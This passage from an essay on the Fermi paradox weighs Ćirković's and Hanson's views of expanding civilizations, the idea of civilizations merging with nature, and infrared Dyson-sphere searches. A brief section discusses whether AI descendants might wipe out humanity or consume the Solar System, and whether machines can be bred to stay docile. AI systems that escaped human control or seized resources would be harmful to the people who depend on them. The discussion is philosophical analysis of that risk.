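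Hanson's side has to make assumptions too. Expanders must be able to reproduce far from home, which might be hard for the machines Hanson described. He expected them to depend heavily on one another and to be unable to make their own parts or gather their own energy. Unlike a bacterium, which carries all the machinery it needs to multiply, a ship from Hanson's economy would have to carry or rebuild an industrial base. His firms also pay taxes and face regulation, so governments would still exist and could try to forbid colonization. And the colonists' descendants would have to keep wanting to expand, although they could redesign their own motives.

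A similar dispute is under way about AI on Earth. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how he and Simon Friederich recently published a fairly reassuring account of AI evolution, and how three biologists and AI scholars then argued against such accounts and warned of the threat from "Evolvable AI". One reason for reassurance is that selection can produce docile animals as well as aggressive ones. Dogs, for example, became obedient because people chose which of them would breed. A civilization could select its machines in the same way while it controlled their reproduction, but that control would be very difficult to keep once some had left for other stars.

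Hanson's assumptions are easier to satisfy, because his conclusion requires only one successful expander, while Ćirković's requires every potential expander to fail or hold back. But if civilizations are common, Hanson's reasoning implies that one should have reached us already. His answer is the Great Filter, some step between lifeless matter and an expanding civilization that almost nothing gets past. Ćirković thought this idea mostly misplaced, since only the few civilizations on their way to becoming empires would need to be filtered. The absence of visible empires fits both explanations, and Ćirković claimed only that it gave the city-state model weak support.

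### Ćirković on AI and the human future

Ćirković welcomes the prospect of postbiological evolution for our own species. He has claimed that at least four classes of argument count against the idea that AI, whether human-level or superintelligent, is in itself a credible threat to humanity's existence. He accepts that the transition has dangers, but thinks people should openly support it.

In *The penalty of Adams*, his 2026 review of books by Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker, Ćirković called it "unsupported nonsense" to infer that AI will exterminate us if it is the next step in evolution. He again argued that older forms of life can survive the arrival of newer ones, as bacteria did. He is right about the biology, but this shows only that our extinction would not be inevitable. Bacteria survived because there were still places for them to live. Whether there would be room for us depends on what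 the machines do with the Solar System. The city-state model is not reassuring, because the advanced civilizations of *Against the Empire* use all the energy of their home planetary system, which in this case would be ours. Machines that left for cold interstellar space might be less dangerous to us.

Ćirković also quoted Hanson's argument that future AIs will be our descendants, and that natural selection favors instincts to support one's descendants even when they are very different. This is a strange argument for him to use. Natural selection gave us those instincts because children carry their parents' genes, which AIs will not. Hanson could reply that AIs will inherit our culture and designs, but then selection would continue without genes, and Ćirković's case against the empire-state depends on selection ending.

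The essay strongly supports settling space. Ćirković worried that Earth's cultures are becoming more alike, which might let a single destructive ideology take over the world, and he agreed with the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin that a space frontier would help. Settling Mars is compatible with the city-state model. In 2008 Ćirković had suggested that most reasons for traveling beyond the Solar System would disappear once civilization had spread through it. But a compact, closely connected civilization would tend to become uniform for the same reason Earth is becoming so. If distance protects diversity, there would still be a reason to go to other stars, although uniformity would make it easier to keep everyone at home.

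Ćirković also insisted that humanity would not really disappear if it changed into a posthuman form that kept all human values, knowledge and creativity and added more. His 2008 argument, however, depended on many human motives fading along with biology. Both could be true if values can outlast the drives they grew out of, but someone would have to work out which are values and which are drives. He had proposed a "post-sociobiology" to study what stays stable in postbiological development, and suggested Dick's Intelligence Principle as a possible key part of it, though the love of exploration could be another.

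## If advanced civilizations look like nature, what can SETI find?

Most answers to the Fermi paradox assume that civilizations are rare, short-lived or unwilling to travel. If reintegration happens, they could be common, ancient and close by. Astronomers would have missed them because whatever they built looks like ordinary stars, dust and planets. Our telescopes may already have recorded some of it.

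### Four classes of civilization

The closest astronomical treatment of this idea comes from Ivanov, Beamín and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations*. They credited it to Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* and also found it in Stanisław Lem's 1971 essay "The New Cosmogony". They sorted civilizations by how they deal with their environment:

- Class 0 uses the environment as it is, as animals mostly do.
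- Class 1 changes the environment to suit itself, for example with clothes and buildings.
- Class 2 changes itself to suit the environment, for example through genetic engineering.
- Class 3 merges with the environment and turns dead matter into thinking matter.

Ivanov and colleagues gave several reasons for moving from Class 1 to Class 2. Humans evolved for short lives in small groups on the savannah, so we could gain a lot by redesigning ourselves. A species that can adapt its own bodies can live in more places, and its members need not agree on how to change the world they share. The step to Class 3 has much less support. They expected self-modification to gradually remove the boundary between a mind and its surroundings, because they assumed that the ultimate goal of intelligence is to spread.

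They then combined these classes with the Kardashev scale in a diagram that has energy on one axis and integration with the environment on the other. A civilization can advance along one axis without the other, because biological research takes little energy. Humanity can already edit genes, though it is far from Type I. (Ivanov and colleagues wrote that we use about 70 percent of a Type I civilization's energy, apparently because they read Ćirković's rating of 0.72 as a percentage. The scale is logarithmic and the real figure is about 0.2 percent, which helps their case.)

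If progress does not require more energy, it need not make a civilization easier to detect. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that this weakens the Fermi paradox, and that we cannot even rule out a Type III civilization in the Milky Way. They advised SETI researchers to look for radar, radio and laser emissions from civilizations near our own level, and for deliberate beacons from advanced ones, such as stars doped with rare or unstable elements.

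The advice about beacons creates a new problem for the reintegration explanation. A merged civilization that wanted company would know that it looked natural, so it would have a reason to build a beacon. If a thorough search finds none, reintegration will explain the silence only if we also assume that nobody wants to talk. In *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context* (2006), Ćirković had already warned against assuming that aliens are willing to communicate. He also pointed out that distant civilizations see the Solar System as it was before human civilization developed, so they have little reason to signal to us.

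### Energy leaves as heat

A civilization can look natural only if its waste heat does. Astronomers describe the energy budget of a structure around a star with a simple equation:

α + ε = γ + ν,

where α is the starlight it captures, ε is energy from other sources, γ is the heat it gives off and ν is energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio. If ε and ν are negligible, the heat equals the captured starlight. Better engineering lets a civilization do more with each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat.

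How much this matters depends on how much energy the civilization uses. If it used its star's whole output, about 4×10³³ erg per second for a star like the Sun, it would radiate all of that energy back out, mostly as infrared. If it used 4×10¹⁹ erg per second, Kardashev's original figure for Type I, its heat would be about 10⁻¹⁴ of the star's light. That is only a forty-thousandth of the sunlight a planet like the Earth intercepts, so no existing telescope could detect it from another star.

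Ivanov and colleagues thought a very advanced civilization might escape detection by controlling its waste. This works for a civilization that uses little energy, but not for one that uses a galaxy's energy output, such as the one in their diagram that has turned its galaxy into a computer. They acknowledged that infrared searches might detect its heat. So merging with the environment, in their sense of turning it into thinking matter, could make a civilization very conspicuous.

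Running everything colder only moves the heat to longer wavelengths. A shell that radiated all the Sun's power at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 K the radius would be a hundred times larger, almost six times Neptune's distance. *Slysh haloes* (2026) examines the cold computing that Ćirković and Bradbury predicted and concludes that it would produce large, cold structures visible in the far infrared and at submillimeter wavelengths, even if they used only a small part of the star's light. Ćirković pointed out in 2006 that searches for room-temperature shells might be using the wrong wavelengths.

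Reintegration with nature therefore explains less about why we haven't detected advanced civilizations than it first seems to. A civilization that uses little energy is invisible from a distance whether or not it has merged with its environment. If it uses a lot, it will give off waste heat however natural its machines are, so merging helps to hide it only if astronomers see that heat and attribute it to a natural source.

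A swarm of large solar collectors could be mistaken for warm dust, because both glow in the infrared, but astronomers can tell them apart by several tests. For example, dust absorbs more blue light than red, while a swarm blocks both equally. Silicate dust also leaves marks in the spectrum near 10 and 18 micrometers. But if the machines were the size of dust grains and made of similar minerals, they might pass as dust in every test. This version of reintegration would best explain why SETI has found nothing, but nobody has shown that such machines are possible.

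### What infrared searches have found

A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would look fainter than astronomers would expect from its rotation speed. Erik Zackrisson and colleagues searched for such galaxies in 2015 and derived the limit that Ivanov and colleagues reported, that at most 0.3 percent of nearby disk galaxies are Type III. The following year Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden completely behind a very cold screen and found none among roughly three million.

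In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (August 2026), Curtis, Rowland and colleagues reported a search that could detect much smaller projects. They took measurements of 129 nearby galaxies in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, and modeled the stars, dust and central black hole of each. In all 129 cases, adding a swarm of collectors to the model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

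To find out what they could have missed, Curtis and colleagues added artificial swarms to the data and ran 1,419 tests. They could detect a swarm that captured 4 or 5 percent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars, or about 20 percent in dusty spirals. Older searches based on infrared colors had ruled out only civilizations that captured 50 to 80 percent. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight.

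These results place strong limits on galactic empires but barely constrain modest civilizations. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighboring galaxy, using their method to look for us. The astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light-years. The method also applies only to swarms warmer than about 100 K, so it would miss the coldest computers.

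Searches around single stars can detect smaller projects, but they have produced false alarms. In 2024 a Swedish-led team, Project Hephaistos, searched about five million stars and found seven M dwarfs (small, cool stars) that appeared to emit more infrared than expected. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared came from a galaxy far behind the star, which the older WISE telescope had blurred together with it. The galaxy was about one arcsecond from the star on the sky, at least a hundred times farther than a Dyson sphere would have been.

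The Hephaistos team had expected few such coincidences because it had counted only stars that WISE detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues thought that similar galaxies might account for all seven candidates. Later work added three more, according to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026). In September 2026, *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* described another case. Warm dust is a plausible explanation, but the WISE data cannot rule out a hidden background source either.

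### Civilizations before they merge

Even if every civilization ends up looking like nature, each should be visible for a while first. The average number visible at any time is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long each stays visible. Suppose, for illustration, that one arises in the Galaxy every 1,000 years and stays visible for 1,000 years. On average, one would be visible, and if they arise at random, there is a 37 percent chance that none is visible now. Over five billion years, the Galaxy would have produced five million civilizations, nearly all of which would now look like nature. If each stayed visible for 10,000 years instead, ten would be visible on average, and the chance that none is visible would be about 1 in 22,000.

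"Visible" here means that someone with good enough instruments, looking in the right place, could see them. Ivanov and colleagues cited an estimate that SETI has covered between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻¹⁸ of the possibilities it would need to check in the Milky Way. A few young civilizations could easily have escaped notice, so a brief visible phase is not a serious problem for reintegration. But it does weaken the advice to look for civilizations near our own level. A shorter phase makes reintegration a better explanation for the silence and also leaves fewer such civilizations to find.

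The absence of durable artifacts is harder to explain. Ćirković observed in 2006 that explaining the silence means accounting for the missing artifacts as well as the missing civilizations. He compared a Dyson sphere to the pyramids of Egypt, which have long outlasted their builders. If all five million civilizations in the example had built partial Dyson spheres that lasted a billion years, the Galaxy would now contain about a million of them. The Hephaistos sample of five million stars includes about one in 20,000 of the Galaxy's stars, so it would contain about 50 of these spheres. If only one civilization in a thousand had built one, the expected number would fall to 0.05, and finding none would be unsurprising.

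A similar limit applies to whole galaxies. If every disk galaxy had gone through one Type III phase at some random time in the past five billion years, the 0.3 percent limit would mean that these phases lasted no more than about 15 million years on average. A Type III civilization might take longer than that to build.

The best reply is that civilizations merge with nature before they build anything as large as a Dyson sphere, so they never have one to dismantle. Likavčan suggested that nature and technology might become indistinguishable at Type I or even sooner. But humanity is already approaching Type I and has shown little sign of merging, so in our case the process would have to start soon.

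### Would one exception break the silence?

Ćirković's own rule of non-exclusivity counts against explanations that need many civilizations to do the same thing independently, and reintegration seems to be such an explanation.

His defenders could answer that the same cause could affect all the civilizations. Ćirković gave the example of a gamma-ray burst, which could set back life across a large part of the Galaxy at once and so explain why many planets are silent. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so if they made conspicuous technology impossible to sustain, no coincidence would be needed. However, the known laws allow Dyson spheres. They limit how efficient a machine can be and how fast it can lose heat, but a civilization can stay within both limits and still shine brightly in the infrared.

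A better reply is that most exceptions would not be conspicuous enough to detect. If a civilization built one partial Dyson sphere and stayed at home, the chance that its star is in the Hephaistos sample would be only about 1 in 20,000. An earlier search by the same project reached about 16,000 light-years, but it set only weak limits on how common Dyson spheres are, except for those that capture most of their star's light. So thousands of civilizations could have failed to merge without anyone on Earth knowing.

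This reply does not cover a civilization that spreads. One that settled the Galaxy and used much of its starlight would be obvious, and there has been ample time for that to happen. To explain why we see none, reintegration must stop nearly every civilization that could expand before it gets far. The city-state model has the same difficulty.

### Vinn's minds without technology

Vinn offered a more radical reason for the silence. He defined civilization as a set of technologies that help intelligent beings to exist, think and explore, and argued that humans need it only because we are limited. Writing, for example, makes up for poor memory, and telescopes for weak eyes. An unlimited intellect, as he conceived it, could do without civilization. Vinn presumed that all successful technological civilizations eventually create minds close to this ideal and then abandon their technology. Some minds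 might even evolve directly into this state. The most and least advanced minds in the universe might therefore both lack technological civilization.

The argument shows that intelligence need not come with cities and radio transmitters. But the ideal mind it describes has unlimited memory and processing power, which no physical system with finite matter and energy can have. A real mind that came close would need a great deal of matter and energy. Even if its body did the computing that machines had once done for it, it would still give off heat, and astronomers using an infrared telescope could not tell whether that heat came from a machine or a body.

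Vinn also went too far when he called the absence of technological signs evidence of "maturity", because we would see the same absence if there were no minds out there. He also explicitly assumed that all successful civilizations take this path, but gave no reason why none would keep its machines.

### Why search for engineering works?

Ćirković spent years urging astronomers to look for the engineering of advanced civilizations, which is odd if he expected them to look like nature. In *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, he called for "Dysonian" SETI, which looks for artifacts and other traces instead of messages. He thought this had the best chance of success of any kind of SETI, partly because large structures last much longer than the habit of sending radio signals. His preference for Dyson spheres over the Sustainability Solution also suggests that he expected advanced civilizations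 to build things we could detect.

As a search strategy, this is compatible with reintegration. Astronomers can only find what is detectable, so it makes sense to look for civilizations that have not merged, or for ruins that others left before merging. Ćirković argued similarly in his review of the Kardashev scale that one Type III civilization is a better target than perhaps a million at our level.

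It is harder to defend as a view of where civilizations are heading. In that review Ćirković described a scenario he called "Introdus", after the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, in which a whole civilization lives in virtual reality on computers so small and efficient that nobody could distinguish their heat from the natural background. He called such exceptions to the Kardashev scale "too rare, bizarre", and of little apparent practical importance. Yet two years later he expected reintegration in a "sufficiently broad subset" of postbiological scenarios. An Introdus civilization need not have merged with nature, but it would be just as hard to find. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that reintegration could happen in many imaginable futures but still be rare among actual civilizations. In the second case, reintegration would do little to explain the Fermi paradox.

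### Could any observation count against it?

If SETI finds nothing, we cannot tell whether the Galaxy is empty or full of civilizations that have merged with nature, because we would expect to find nothing in either case. Further unsuccessful searches can rule out other kinds of civilization that would be conspicuous, but they do not help us decide between these two possibilities.

Finding one ancient Dyson sphere would refute Likavčan's suggestion that merging always comes early, but not Ćirković's claim, because its builders could fall outside the subset that merges. Evidence against his claim would require observing many civilizations of different ages. If the oldest were as conspicuous as the young ones, there would be no trend towards reintegration. If older ones were harder to distinguish from their surroundings, his claim would gain support. But a survey would miss civilizations that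 had merged completely, so even a good one would be biased against his thesis.

Ćirković did believe that unconventional ideas of this kind were testable in general. In 2006 he listed an early version of the thesis, Karl Schroeder's suggestion that advanced civilizations will move their thinking into their environment, among hypotheses that ordinary SETI could not test but other methods could. In his Kardashev review he predicted that as detectors improve, astronomers will find more and more objects that are hard to explain as natural. Astronomers might slowly come to accept that engineering explains these objects best, without any single moment of discovery.

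So far, observations with a better telescope have found ordinary explanations for two of the Hephaistos candidates. This counts slightly against Ćirković's prediction but hardly at all against reintegration, which would leave few oddities to find. In Lem's "The New Cosmogony", the works of ancient civilizations are the laws of physics themselves, and Ćirković noted that these civilizations might be detectable through their influence on those laws. Detection would require some difference between what they made and what would have existed without them, and a perfect merger with nature would remove that difference.

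Our own civilization is the only one whose history we can check, and its record is mixed. Vinn noted that radio leakage from the Earth peaked in the mid-20th century and has since declined because transmitters have become more efficient and better aimed, which is the kind of change Schroeder predicted. But our power consumption has grown exponentially over the past two centuries, and almost all of it leaves the Earth as heat.
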